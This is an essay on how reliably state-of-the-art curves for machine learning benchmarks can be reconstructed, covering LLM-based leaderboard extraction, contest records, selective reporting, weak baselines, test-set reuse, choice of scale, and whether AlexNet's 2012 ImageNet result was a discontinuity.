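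Large language models can easily copy scores from papers, but they are much less reliable at describing the results completely. In the MetaLead tests, Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro found 99% of the scores. A complete description also had to include the training dataset, the test dataset and the role of the method in the paper, as well as the items that AxCell extracted. When the researchers supplied a list of possible names, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 score, 48.9. Without a list, the best was 30.0, from OpenAI's o4-mini. The models had particular trouble with datasets. Some gave the same name for the training and test data, and others added "(test)" to one of them, which an exact comparison counts as a different name.

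The effect on whole leaderboards was worse. Even with the list of names, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified fewer than half of the 283 leaderboards, and its rankings barely resembled the correct ones.

*LAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that look much better. For leaderboards of 20 methods, its system had a precision of about 70% and a recall of about 68%, but these percentages measure whether the entries fit the requested topic, not whether the scores are correct. With GPT-4o, the system took two minutes to do a job that took a person almost 19. It also discards papers from before a chosen date, which suits a list of current methods but removes the older results needed to reconstruct a history.

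The most accurate recent system, described in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026), avoids errors by rejecting anything doubtful. It covers programs that learn from networks of connected items, such as molecules or citations. A fairly small language model reads the papers, and its website draws a SOTA curve for each dataset. By October 2026, the system had extracted 27,723 results from 885 papers.

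| System | Papers in test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxCell, from Kardas and colleagues | 516 | 37.4% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a list of names, tested by Timmer and colleagues | 43 | 46.6% | 52.3% |
| o4-mini without a list, tested by Timmer and colleagues | 43 | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| Graph-learning leaderboard, from Ritzert | 10 | 99.2% | 63.9% |

The rows are not directly comparable. MetaLead required more details for each result than the others did. Ritzert's system covers one narrow field with a fixed set of datasets, and Ritzert removed rows already known to be incompatible before calculating the final figures. The test also used only ten papers, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. Still, the high precision seems credible because copying numbers from papers is no longer much of a problem. When Ritzert compared six language models on those papers, their numbers differed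 by more than rounding in only 30 of 16,298 comparisons, excluding one dataset where the models also confused units.

The low recall comes mostly from a cautious check of whether results were compatible. The system detected 96.1% of the datasets on which papers reported results before this check, and kept 62.1% after it. If each record had a 63.9% chance of being extracted, independently of the others, a SOTA curve with five records would be complete only about one time in nine. Missing records would merge smaller steps into larger ones, making progress look more sudden than it was.

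The averaging method can also change the reported accuracy. When Timmer, Wan and Hou repeated an earlier experiment, recall was 47.5% averaged over papers but 34.9% when they pooled all the results, which gave more weight to papers with many results. For rebuilding a curve, recall of record-setting results probably matters more, but none of these evaluations measures it.

### Papers from the 1990s and 2000s

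None of these systems seems to have been tested systematically on the papers that matter most for the period before AlexNet. The collection behind AxCell runs from 2007 to 2020. Wu and colleagues deliberately collect recent work, and the graph learning work that Ritzert tracks dates largely from the past decade.

Part of the reason is that AxCell, LAG and Ritzert's system all need LaTeX source, which they get from arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication. About 90% of the papers in AxCell's collection had source files there. About 80% of papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2022–2024 are on arXiv, so coverage is incomplete even for recent work. Many older papers exist only as PDFs, and some of those are scans of printed pages.

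A PDF records where characters sit on a page but usually not which table cell they belong to. The system that scored 7.5 against AxCell's 25.8 worked from PDFs, and Kardas and colleagues attributed part of its difficulty to tables extracted with the wrong cells. With a scan, a program also has to recognise the characters, and if it reads an error rate of 0.89% as 0.39%, it creates a false record that may hide several genuine ones. Current models can read images of pages directly, so scans may be less of an obstacle than they were in 2020. Ritzert is working on a way to use PDFs, but nobody appears to have measured how well any of these systems reads old PDFs.

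Even accurately extracted results may not be comparable, because researchers could split the same dataset into training and test examples in different ways. MNIST came with a fixed split, but researchers made their own for datasets that had none. One group might train on half of the examples and another on nine tenths, and both would report an error rate under the same dataset name. The second group could get a lower error rate without a better method, because it had more training data.

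If an automatic system accepts such results, some steps in the curve will come from changes in the test, but if it rejects them, it may lose most of the early history. Ritzert's system excludes custom settings when it detects them, but Ritzert admits that incompatible results can still end up in the same table and that even people find compatibility hard to judge. For old papers, a sensible compromise would be to have a program extract every candidate result, along with the passage that describes the split, and have a person decide which results belong together. That would still take far less time than reading the papers.

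### Contest pages and LeCun's MNIST table

Contest organisers avoid many of these problems because they score every entry on the same test set and know when they scored it. The ImageNet and PASCAL VOC organisers kept each year's results on their websites long after the contests ended, and NIST did the same for its translation evaluations. Copies of some results also survive elsewhere. Russakovsky and colleagues report the winning ImageNet scores, and Grace's survey reprints NIST's speech chart and some of the PASCAL VOC scores.

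The original pages are still worth consulting because they list the losing entries. A copy that gives only each year's winner is enough for a SOTA curve, but with the full list a researcher can draw separate curves for neural networks and engineered features, where the teams described their methods.

Yann LeCun's MNIST page is a similar source for a benchmark without a contest. It groups dozens of results by type of method, with error rates ranging from 12% for a simple linear classifier in 1998 to 0.23% for a committee of convolutional networks in 2012. It includes many neural networks that never held the record, as well as the results from the 1990s that Benenson's table lacks. LeCun and his co-authors ran many of the early experiments themselves, including the 12% linear classifier. The later scores come mostly from other researchers' papers, so for those years the page still depends on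 what people chose to publish.

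## Missing results, selective reporting and weak comparisons

Even a complete contest page lists only the methods that somebody entered. Researchers also tend to publish only their best runs, compare new methods with poor versions of old ones, and reuse the same test items for years. Any of these habits can make progress look faster or more sudden than it was, but the size of the effect varies enormously.

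### A method that enters late

The ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 used engineered methods and had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. AlexNet, a neural method, reached 16.4% in 2012. If a neural method had improved steadily to that score by removing a third of its remaining errors each year, it would have had error rates of 36.9% in 2010 and 24.6% in 2011. These two earlier neural scores are hypothetical.

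| Year | Best engineered method | Neural method | Record if the neural method enters every year | Record if it enters only in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 36.9% | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.8% |
| 2012 | – | 16.4% | 16.4% | 16.4% |

If the method's inventors enter it every year, the record falls by 3.6 points and then by 8.2, so the final step equals 2.3 years of progress at the previous year's rate. If they wait until 2012, the record falls by 2.4 points and then by 9.4, so the final step equals 3.9 years of progress, although the method is the same.

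As with the results missing from Benenson's CIFAR-10 table, the gap both enlarges the next step and slows the trend before it.

Even with yearly entries, this curve would not be smooth. The neural method's 36.9% never set a record, so the record would still fall more than twice as much in the second year as in the first.

A method can be absent because running it was impractical at the time. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that without graphics cards, their networks for Chinese characters would have needed more than a year of training. With the cards, one pass through the data took 3.4 hours and the whole training took a few days. Calling such a network "missing" from a contest held before the hardware was available would be misleading, because if nobody could have trained it then, the later jump in the curve reflects a real jump in what people could do.

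Lack of funding is another possible reason for missing neural results. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language researchers about the history of their field. Some complained that funders had neglected ideas that did not do well on benchmarks right away, and that neural networks had languished until 2011 as a result. Others thought benchmarks had helped the field abandon elegant methods that worked badly. Because these are recollections from one field, they make it plausible that neural results are missing but do not show how many.

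### The contests before AlexNet

The ImageNet curve may well have a gap of this kind. Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, won several other contests in 2011 and 2012 with networks trained on graphics cards. A curve of ImageNet results includes none of those wins.

| Date | Contest | Task |
|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | German traffic signs, online stage | Naming the sign in a photograph |
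| May or June 2011 | ICDAR Chinese handwriting | Naming characters from images |
| August 2011 | German traffic signs, final | Naming the sign in a photograph |
| March 2012 | ISBI | Dividing images into regions |
| September 2012 | ICPR | Finding dividing cells in images of breast cancer |

Most of these dates come from Jürgen Schmidhuber, the director of the institute. Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution*, describes four wins in a row, starting with the Chinese contest. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), he counts eight wins by 2012, all on secret test sets. Schmidhuber (2012) adds in an announcement that the earliest three were handwriting contests in 2009, which his group won with recurrent networks, which process their input as a sequence. He has an obvious interest in getting credit, and his dates for two of the contests vary by a month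 or two across these accounts. People on the organisers' side have also given accounts of the Chinese and traffic sign contests.

The Chinese contest ran three times, so we know when convolutional networks arrived. *Online and Offline Handwritten Chinese Character Recognition* (Zhang, Bengio and Liu, 2016) reports that every system in the 2010 contest used traditional methods. In 2011 the Swiss team entered the first convolutional network used for the task, and it won the image part of the contest. In 2013 convolutional networks won both that part and the part based on recordings of pen movements. A curve of the winning scores would therefore include the late entry of a new method in 2011, a year before the same happened at ImageNet.

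The gain was also similar in size to AlexNet's, at least by one measure. The February 2012 result on Chinese characters by Cireşan and colleagues, which used images from the institute that ran the contest, removed 35% of the remaining errors. AlexNet removed 36% of the errors in the ImageNet record later that year. On pen recordings of Chinese characters, the error fell from 7.61% to 5.61%, a reduction of 26%. The Chinese image task was large, with almost 940,000 training images and nearly four times as many categories as the ImageNet contest, but the characters were tiny and had no background, which made the task much easier in other ways.

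*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reports the results of the traffic sign contest, which had 43 kinds of sign and more than 12,000 test images in its final.

| Entrant | Error rate in the final |
|---|---|
| Committee of convolutional networks (Cireşan's team) | 0.54% |
| Average person | 1.16% |
| Convolutional network by Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun | 1.69% |
| Random forest, a vote among 500 decision trees, using engineered features | 3.86% |

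The dataset was new, so there is no earlier trend to compare these scores with. They show that convolutional networks were ahead of engineered features in August 2011, but not how quickly they had taken the lead.

Anyone who looks only at the ImageNet contest will date the success of convolutional networks to October 2012, more than a year too late. Cireşan and colleagues had posted a paper about their graphics-card program on 1 February 2011, so an ImageNet entry that year seems plausible, though nobody knows what it would have scored. They shrank the traffic signs to 48 pixels across, and a network for large photographs needed far more computation, so the 24.6% for 2011 in the invented example could easily be too optimistic.

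How well a method appears to perform also depends on who enters it. The page *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*, from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, lists every entry from January 2011, including the failures. Leaving aside one that got almost everything wrong, entries labelled as purely convolutional networks had accuracies from 90.19% to 98.97%. The best method without a neural network scored 97.88%. One team entered three convolutional networks, and all three did worse than the organisers' baseline, a simple linear classifier. The best convolutional network overall beat the best method without a neural network by 1.1 points, but if only that team had tried convolutional networks, they would have appeared to trail by 3.5 points.

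### Publishing only the best

Lists like that one are rare because researchers seldom publish their failures. Participants in interviews by Gururaja and colleagues said that benchmark improvements are the only results reviewers accept without further justification. One said that a typical paper's immediate goal has to be "to get another 2%" and earn the boldface entry in the table.

If researchers publish only record-setting results, the SOTA curve stays the same, but the evidence needed to plot a separate curve for neural networks is lost. If they also hold back small records, the SOTA curve changes too, because several small improvements appear as one larger jump.

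A subtler problem is that a group may run the same method many times and report the best score. Networks usually start from random weights, so two training runs of the same network end with slightly different error rates. Suppose the scores of these runs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a measure of their spread. On average, the best run beats the mean by the following amounts.

| Number of runs | Average advantage of the best run |
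|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 27 | 2.00σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

The digit-reading networks of Cireşan and colleagues indicate the size of σ. They trained 35 networks for their MNIST record and published the score of each. Five of these learned from digits stretched or squeezed to a width of 20 pixels, with error rates of 0.36%, 0.41%, 0.43%, 0.50% and 0.29%. The average was about 0.40%, with a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points. The best of the five was 1.4 standard deviations better than the average, a slightly larger gap than expected from the table.

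The best run's 0.29% beat the previous best single network, the 0.35% from 2010, but the average of 0.40% only equalled a convolutional network from 2003. Whether single networks improved at all on MNIST in the nine years after 2003 therefore depends on whether the best run or the average run is used. Cireşan and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging the answers of all 35 networks, which gave their record of 0.23%.

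If everyone had always reported the best of ten runs, with the same standard deviation σ between runs, the whole curve would be too low by 1.54σ on average, but its steps would be the right size. The steps become too large or too small when the number of runs changes. If σ is 0.08 points, reporting the best of ten runs instead of a single run lowers the error by 0.12 points on average, and reporting the best of a hundred lowers it by 0.20 points, even if the method is no better. Repeating a run takes less time on faster computers, so the number of runs has probably grown over time.

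These amounts are large compared with the progress on MNIST, where the best single network improved by only 0.05 points from 2003 to 2010, but trivial compared with AlexNet's lead of almost ten points in 2012. Luck of this kind cannot explain that lead unless repeated runs varied vastly more on ImageNet than on MNIST.

Luck can also create a plateau. Suppose a method with a true error rate of 0.40% gets 0.29% on a good run. A later method with a true error rate of 0.32% then fails to set a record on an ordinary run. The curve shows a leap followed by stagnation, even though the methods were improving gradually.

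The clearest evidence of this practice comes from Chatbot Arena, a much more recent benchmark where visitors enter a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these comparisons and found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs.

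To see how much luck was involved, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margins of error, around 20 points each way, so chance alone could explain it. A company could have gained four places by submitting the same model twice and withdrawing the lower score. If those margins are ordinary 95% intervals, σ is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score a little over 20 points too high on average.

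Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may be real, and developers can sensibly choose the better version. The published score still overstates that version's quality, because luck makes a version more likely to come first. Several members of the research team work for Cohere, which competes on the site, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than its rivals. They recommended that the site publish every score and limit each company to about three private versions at a time.

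Researchers using MNIST or CIFAR-10 never needed such an arrangement, because they had the test labels on their own computers and could check as many versions as they wanted. The January traffic sign list records this kind of searching. One participant submitted 41 entries within three days, with accuracies from 3.67% to 96.34% and a median of 96.05%. An ordinary paper would probably have reported only the 96.34%, or perhaps a few of the better variants.

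### Weak comparison methods

Authors can also make an improvement look larger by choosing a weak method for comparison. In February 2012, Cireşan and colleagues reported a record error of 0.23% on MNIST. Their summary listed this as a 41% reduction because they compared it with 0.39%, the best result from outside their own group. Elsewhere in the paper they gave a reduction of at least 34%, which corresponds to their own 2010 result of 0.35%. But a committee of their networks had already reached 0.27%, so the reduction on a SOTA curve is only 15%.

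All three percentages are correct, and the paper's tables show what each one compares, but a historian who copied the summary table would draw a step of 0.16 percentage points instead of the actual 0.04. The same table gives a 46% reduction in error, from 5.00% to 2.70%, on a version of the NORB toy images with cluttered backgrounds. Part of that reduction came from training on five times as many images as in the earlier experiments. With the same amount of training data, the new error was 3.57%, a reduction of 29%.

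Contests should reduce the problem of weak comparisons, because rivals tune their own methods, but a strong rival may be absent or do badly on the day. In the traffic sign final, the best method without a neural network had an error of 3.86%, about seven times that of the winning committee. In the online stage seven months earlier, an engineered method had an error of 2.12%, but the team behind it was not among the top three in the final. The two stages used different images, but people found them about equally hard, so the committee's real advantage over engineered features was probably closer to fourfold than sevenfold.

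*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing, and counted 73 claims of a state-of-the-art result. Of these, 34 were for the best result overall, and 39 were for the best result on a restricted version of a task, such as learning from only a few examples.

Aitken and colleagues measured each improvement as a share of the previous best score:

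improvement = (new score − previous best) / previous best

They averaged each paper's improvement over all its measures and datasets. The largest improvement was 255%, and those near the bottom of the ranking were about 1%. For the ten largest improvements, the previous best results dated from January 2020 on average, compared with August 2020 for the ten smallest. Papers with large improvements also included comparisons with slightly fewer earlier results, 3.4 on average instead of 3.9.

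This is what we would expect if old comparison methods inflate improvements, but the evidence is thin. The difference is only seven months, each group has ten papers, and one paper did not date its comparisons. Neglected tasks could also produce this pattern, because their previous results would be old and leave plenty of room for improvement. The measure also favours low starting scores. Going from 10% to 20% counts as an improvement of 100%, while going from 80% to 90% counts as 12.5%. Seven of the ten largest improvements were in restricted settings, where there were fewer competitors and often lower scores to beat.

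The lowest-ranked paper had an average improvement of −18.8%. Its method was worse than an earlier one on nearly every measure, yet its abstract claimed a state-of-the-art result. Reconstructing a curve therefore requires checking the scores rather than relying on state-of-the-art claims.

A better test is to give the older methods the same care as the new ones and see how much of the reported gain remains. Researchers have done this in several fields and often found that little of the gain remained.

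*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), by Timothy Armstrong and colleagues, is an early example from document search. It collected results from papers published between 1998 and 2008 that used standard test collections. Dozens of the papers reported improvements, many of them statistically significant. But the methods they compared against were generally weak, often worse than the median system in the evaluations the collections were made for. Only a handful of the new results beat the best system from those evaluations. The paper found little evidence that search had improved over the decade.

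In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom used an automatic search to tune an LSTM, a recurrent network design from the 1990s, for language modelling, the task of predicting the next word. Language models are usually scored by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct next word a higher probability. Two newer designs had appeared to beat the LSTM, with perplexities of 65.4 and 62.4 on a standard collection of news text, but the tuned LSTM reached 58.3.

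Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim came to a similar conclusion about metric learning, in which a network learns to judge how alike two images are. Papers in this field had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave and colleagues trained the old and new methods under the same conditions and found the improvements were marginal at best. Some earlier papers had given the new method a stronger underlying network than the old one.

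In document search, a SOTA curve would have been nearly flat and would have exposed the weak comparisons, because a result has to beat the actual record to raise the curve, not just a baseline the author chose. In language modelling, the records were real, but people credited them to the wrong cause. The LSTM could have reached a much lower perplexity sooner if someone had tuned it properly, so the curve understates what the old method could do and makes the new designs look more important than they were.

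The same doubt applies to engineered features in 2012, since more computation and better tuning might have lowered their error well below 26%. However, the losing ImageNet teams were trying to win with these methods, so they had more reason to tune them well than authors who only need a baseline for their own method. Re-tuning would also have had to remove more than a third of the errors to close the gap with the winner.

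### One test set, used for years

Researchers who use the same test set for years may gradually adapt their methods to its particular items, even if nobody trains on the test data. This can happen because they keep the ideas that raise the test score and drop those that lower it, and some of the ideas they keep will help only on those items. If so, the curve exaggerates progress more and more as the benchmark ages.

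A rough calculation suggests how much choosing the best result can inflate a record in simple cases. With 10,000 test images and a true accuracy of 90%, the random choice of images shifts a score by about 0.3 points (one standard deviation), so the best of 100 equally good and unrelated methods would look about 0.75 points better than it is. Real methods tend to fail on the same images, which makes the effect smaller, but researchers who build on each other's choices can add to it. An error of this size could matter for the last few records on CIFAR-10 but not for the drop of more than seven points in February 2012.

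The traffic sign contest provided a small check on this because the final used new images. Sermanet and LeCun's team had submitted six entries in the online stage, and the best scored 98.97%. In the final, the team scored 98.31%. The organisers' best linear classifier, which had not been selected in this way, also dropped, from 96.32% to 95.68%. The two drops are almost the same in percentage points, which suggests that the new images were a little harder for programs and that choosing the best entry had not mattered much. But the network's errors rose by 64% and the linear classifier's by only 17%, so by that measure some of the network's online score may have been luck. Even so, the network stayed well ahead of the linear classifier in the final.

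Benjamin Recht and colleagues ran a much larger check in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested many existing programs on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Taken alone, these drops look like strong evidence that years of progress had been adaptation to the old images.

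The order of the programs hardly changed, however, and the newest programs lost the least accuracy. They should have lost the most if adaptation had caused the losses, because their designers had the longest record of test scores to learn from. On CIFAR-10, one of the weakest programs, a simple classifier that compares images with random patches, fell from about 86% to 73%, while the best network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that the programs handled even a small change in difficulty poorly.

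Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou found the same for MNIST in *Cold Case: The Lost MNIST Digits* (2019). They reconstructed 50,000 test digits that the dataset's creators had never released. Error rates on these digits differed slightly from the published ones, but the ranking of methods was still broadly reliable after 25 years of use.

These studies are good evidence against the claim that progress on image benchmarks was mostly overfitting. They support the order of the records better than the exact size of the gains. A one-point gain on the old CIFAR-10 images might have been nearly two points on the new ones, so a reconstructed curve could understate some improvements. Most of the programs in Recht and colleagues' study date from after 2012, so it provides less evidence about engineered features.

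The ImageNet organisers kept their test labels secret partly to prevent this kind of adaptation, and limited each team to two submissions a week. In 2015 they announced that a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had used some 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in about six months. The EFF notebook marks Baidu's 4.58% result as withdrawn.

Training on data that closely resembles the test is a more serious problem than repeated testing. Companies with models in Chatbot Arena can collect the questions visitors ask. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from the site. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, but helped little on other tasks. On a curve of Arena scores, a gain like this would look the same as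 a general improvement.

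## Measuring a jump: the scale, the earlier trend and the 2012 ImageNet result

Even with a complete and accurate list of records, people can disagree about whether one of them was a jump. They have to choose a scale for the scores and an earlier trend to compare the new score with. Nobody disputes the 2012 ImageNet scores, but depending on these choices, AlexNet's win was anywhere from a few months to seven years ahead of the earlier trend.

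### Four scales for an error rate

The raw error rate is the simplest scale, and it is a fair measure of usefulness if every mistake matters equally. If a person has to correct each wrong label by hand, a fall in error from 50% to 49% saves as much work as a fall from 2% to 1%. Raw error can also follow a straight line over time. The speech studies that Roger Moore used would imply a straight line if the training data grew exponentially. The line would eventually have to flatten, because an error rate can't go below zero.

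On a logarithmic scale, equal proportional reductions in error are equal steps. If a program's error rate falls by a third every year, it follows a straight line on this scale and never reaches zero.

The inverse, 1/error, is the average number of items per mistake. A program with an error rate of 2% makes one mistake in 50 items, and at 1% it makes one in 100. This scale suits long jobs that a single mistake can ruin.

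Log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), also show progress by very weak programs. When accuracy rises from 1% to 2%, log error hardly changes, but log-odds change as much as when error falls from 2% to 1%. When errors are rare, log-odds and log error change by nearly the same amount. Chess ratings are similar, since a fixed gap in Elo points corresponds to fixed odds in the expected score.

The table compares three falls in error, using natural logarithms.

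| Fall in error | Raw error | Log-odds | Log error | 1/error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 49% | 1 point | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 26% to 16% | 10 points | 0.61 | 0.49 | 2.4 |
| 2% to 1% | 1 point | 0.70 | 0.69 | 50 |

The jump in the middle row is close to what AlexNet achieved. Compared with the jump in the last row, it is ten times as large on the raw scale, somewhat smaller on the two logarithmic scales, and about a twentieth as large on 1/error.

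AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* argues against the raw error scale because cutting error from 50% to 49% is probably easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. It calls log error and 1/error more plausible. The argument seems right, but it doesn't help to choose between these two scales, which differ greatly at low error rates.

### A slowdown that disappeared

Sarah Constantin, whose essays on performance trends went into the EFF notebook, changed her mind about image recognition because of the scale. In early 2017 she plotted the accuracy of ImageNet winners and saw a sharp improvement in 2012 that then levelled off. She wrote that progress was slowing and that neural networks might be close to their limits.

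She withdrew the claim after readers objected. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points have to shrink as programs approach it, however fast they are improving. She plotted the negative logarithm of the error instead of accuracy and found a roughly straight line from 2010 to 2016, with a discontinuity in 2012.

The winning scores show why. The scores up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the last two come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

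| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall in points | Share of remaining errors removed | Fall in log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 0.09 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 0.45 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 0.34 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% | 0.56 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% | 0.63 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 1.3 in two years | 37% in two years | 0.46 in two years |

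AlexNet's gain is by far the largest in percentage points, but the gains of 2014 and 2015 are both larger in log error.

In a follow-up post that February, Constantin drew the same kind of graph for six image benchmarks, using results that volunteers had collected. Results kept improving on all of them, except possibly MNIST, and some followed clearly straight lines. She took this as a sign of steady returns to computing power. If computing power doubles at regular intervals and log error falls at a constant rate, each doubling removes about the same share of the remaining mistakes. Her interpretation assumes that the programs' use of computing power grew as regularly as the hardware improved, which the graphs don't show. Nearly all of the results came from neural networks, so the graphs provide little evidence about the trend before 2012.

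Progress on ImageNet slowed after 2015, even when measured by the logarithm of the error, which fell by 0.23 a year. But some of the remaining mistakes may have been impossible to remove. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) pointed out in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper, that in some photographs it is unclear which object the label refers to. If such photographs kept the error rate from falling below 1.5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, then the logarithm of the error above that floor fell by 0.51 a year from 2015 to 2017, and the slowdown largely disappears. The same floor makes almost no difference to the comparison between 2011 and 2012, when error rates were far above it.

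### Scaling by human performance

Charts that combine many benchmarks need a common scale, and human performance often provides it. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, plotted popular benchmarks with the first result at −1 and human performance at 0:

normalised score = (score − human score) / (human score − first score)

Adding one to every value gives a scale from 0 to 1. In Kiela and colleagues' chart, programs needed decades to reach the human level on older benchmarks and only a few years on newer ones. They attributed the progress to more computing power, better algorithms and better benchmarks. They mention GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018 that its creators thought was beyond the methods of the time. Programs largely solved it within a year.

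Some of the acceleration is surely real, but this scale can make newer benchmarks look steeper even when progress is no faster. Suppose that programs' error rates fall by 2.5 percentage points a year on two benchmarks, and that people have an error rate of 10% on both. The first program on the older benchmark has an error rate of 60%, so reaching the human level takes 20 years. The first program on the newer one has an error rate of 20%, so it takes four years. On the normalised chart, the newer benchmark's line is five times as steep.

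The choice of first result matters just as much. People misread about 0.2% of the digits in MNIST. If the series starts with the 12% error of LeCun's linear classifier in 1998, the 0.40% error that a convolutional network reached in 2003 covers 98% of the distance to human performance. The same network covers only 44% of the distance if the series starts where Benenson's table does, with an error of 0.56% in 2002.

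Normalising the scores on a single benchmark doesn't change the size of a jump measured in years of earlier progress, because it divides the jump and the earlier yearly rate by the same number. Normalisation becomes misleading when people compare the slopes of different benchmarks.

### From a gain to a number of years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out how the group turned gains into years. For each new result, a researcher first decides which earlier results make up the trend and whether it is a straight line or an exponential. The researcher then calculates:

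discontinuity = (new score − previous score) / yearly rate − years since the previous score

The yearly rate is the average change per year between the first and last results in the chosen period. For method G in the invented benchmark, the formula gives 6/1 − 2 = 4 years.

Several of the rules leave room for judgement. The researchers assumed a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly had another shape, and they leaned towards an exponential in doubtful cases. If progress suddenly sped up, they usually waited for a second fast result before starting a new trend. They did not assess a result with fewer than two earlier results.

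AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It also labels a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged the result to be a clear departure from an established trend. If the earlier results are few or irregular, a new one will often miss any line drawn through them, so a miss isn't very surprising.

The formula subtracts the elapsed time, so catching up after a long stall does not count as a discontinuity. Suppose an error rate falls by one point a year, from 30% in 2000 to 20% in 2010, and nobody improves on it until a new method reaches 12% in 2018. The drop equals eight years of progress at the earlier rate and came eight years after the last improvement, so the discontinuity is zero. Researchers in 2018 would probably still have called it a breakthrough.

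The answer changes if the data include the stall. Suppose a yearly contest had recorded a winning score of 20% every year through 2017. The previous score would be only a year old, and the average rate since 2000 would be 0.59 points a year instead of one. The same drop would equal 13.6 years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of 12.6 years. Anyone who uses this method on a SOTA curve therefore has to decide whether to count from the last record or from the most recent result, even if that result didn't set a record.

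### The result for AlexNet

ImageNet had only two contests before AlexNet, the minimum the method requires. AlexNet's gain on the raw scale was 3.9 years of progress, or 2.9 after subtracting the year that had passed.

AI Impacts did this calculation for three scales and rounded the results to 3, 4 and 6 years. The table adds log-odds and shows the error rate a program would have needed in 2012 to be ten years ahead.

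| Scale | Gain from 2010 to 2011 | Gain from 2011 to 2012 | Discontinuity | Error needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 2.9 years | Below zero |
| Log-odds | 0.12 | 0.57 | 3.7 years | 8.3% |
| Log error | 0.09 | 0.45 | 4.1 years | 9.7% |
| 1/error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 years | 13.3% |

On this basis, AI Impacts concluded that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years on any of its three scales. The arithmetic is right, but a discontinuity that large was impossible on the raw scale. Even a program that labelled every photograph correctly would have lowered the error by only 25.8 points, which is 10.75 years of progress in one year and so a discontinuity of 9.75 years. A ten-year discontinuity was possible on the other two scales but would have required an extraordinary program. On log error, the program would have had to beat the winner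 of the following year's contest.

### How much depends on the 2011 winner

The earlier trend consists of one interval, so a slightly weaker winner in 2011 would have changed the conclusion. If that winner's error rate had been 27.2% instead of 25.8%, the discontinuity would have reached ten years on raw error. A rate of 27.0% would have been enough on log error, and 26.6% on 1/error.

These differences of 0.8 to 1.4 points are larger than the random choice of test photographs would normally produce. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test photographs and scoring each program again. For the 2012 runner-up, whose error was 26.2%, the 99.9% interval extended about half a point in each direction. If the 2011 winner's score was equally uncertain, the discontinuity on 1/error could be from four to eight years.

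The list of entrants matters far more. Only four teams took part in 2011. A team from Xerox won, and the runner-up, from the University of Amsterdam, had an error of 31.0%, worse than the previous year's winning score of 28.2%. Without the Xerox team, the record would not have improved in 2011. The earlier rate of progress would have been zero, and any improvement, including AlexNet's, would have been infinitely large relative to it.

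Removing NEC, the team that won in 2010, has the opposite effect. The Xerox team also took part that year and came second with 33.6%. Without NEC, the record would have fallen by 7.8 points in 2011, almost as much as AlexNet lowered it in 2012. The discontinuity would then be 0.2 years on raw error, 0.7 on log error and 1.5 on 1/error. Because one team's absence can change the trend this much, the trend is too weak to support any verdict about a jump.

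The test also changed, because the organisers replaced some of the thousand categories in 2011 and again in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the scores comparable because the number of categories and training photographs stayed about the same. This can be checked because Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained and tested AlexNet on the 2010 photographs, the only ones with published test labels. The lowest error rate on those photographs was 28.2% in 2010, 25.7% in 2011 and 17.0% with AlexNet.

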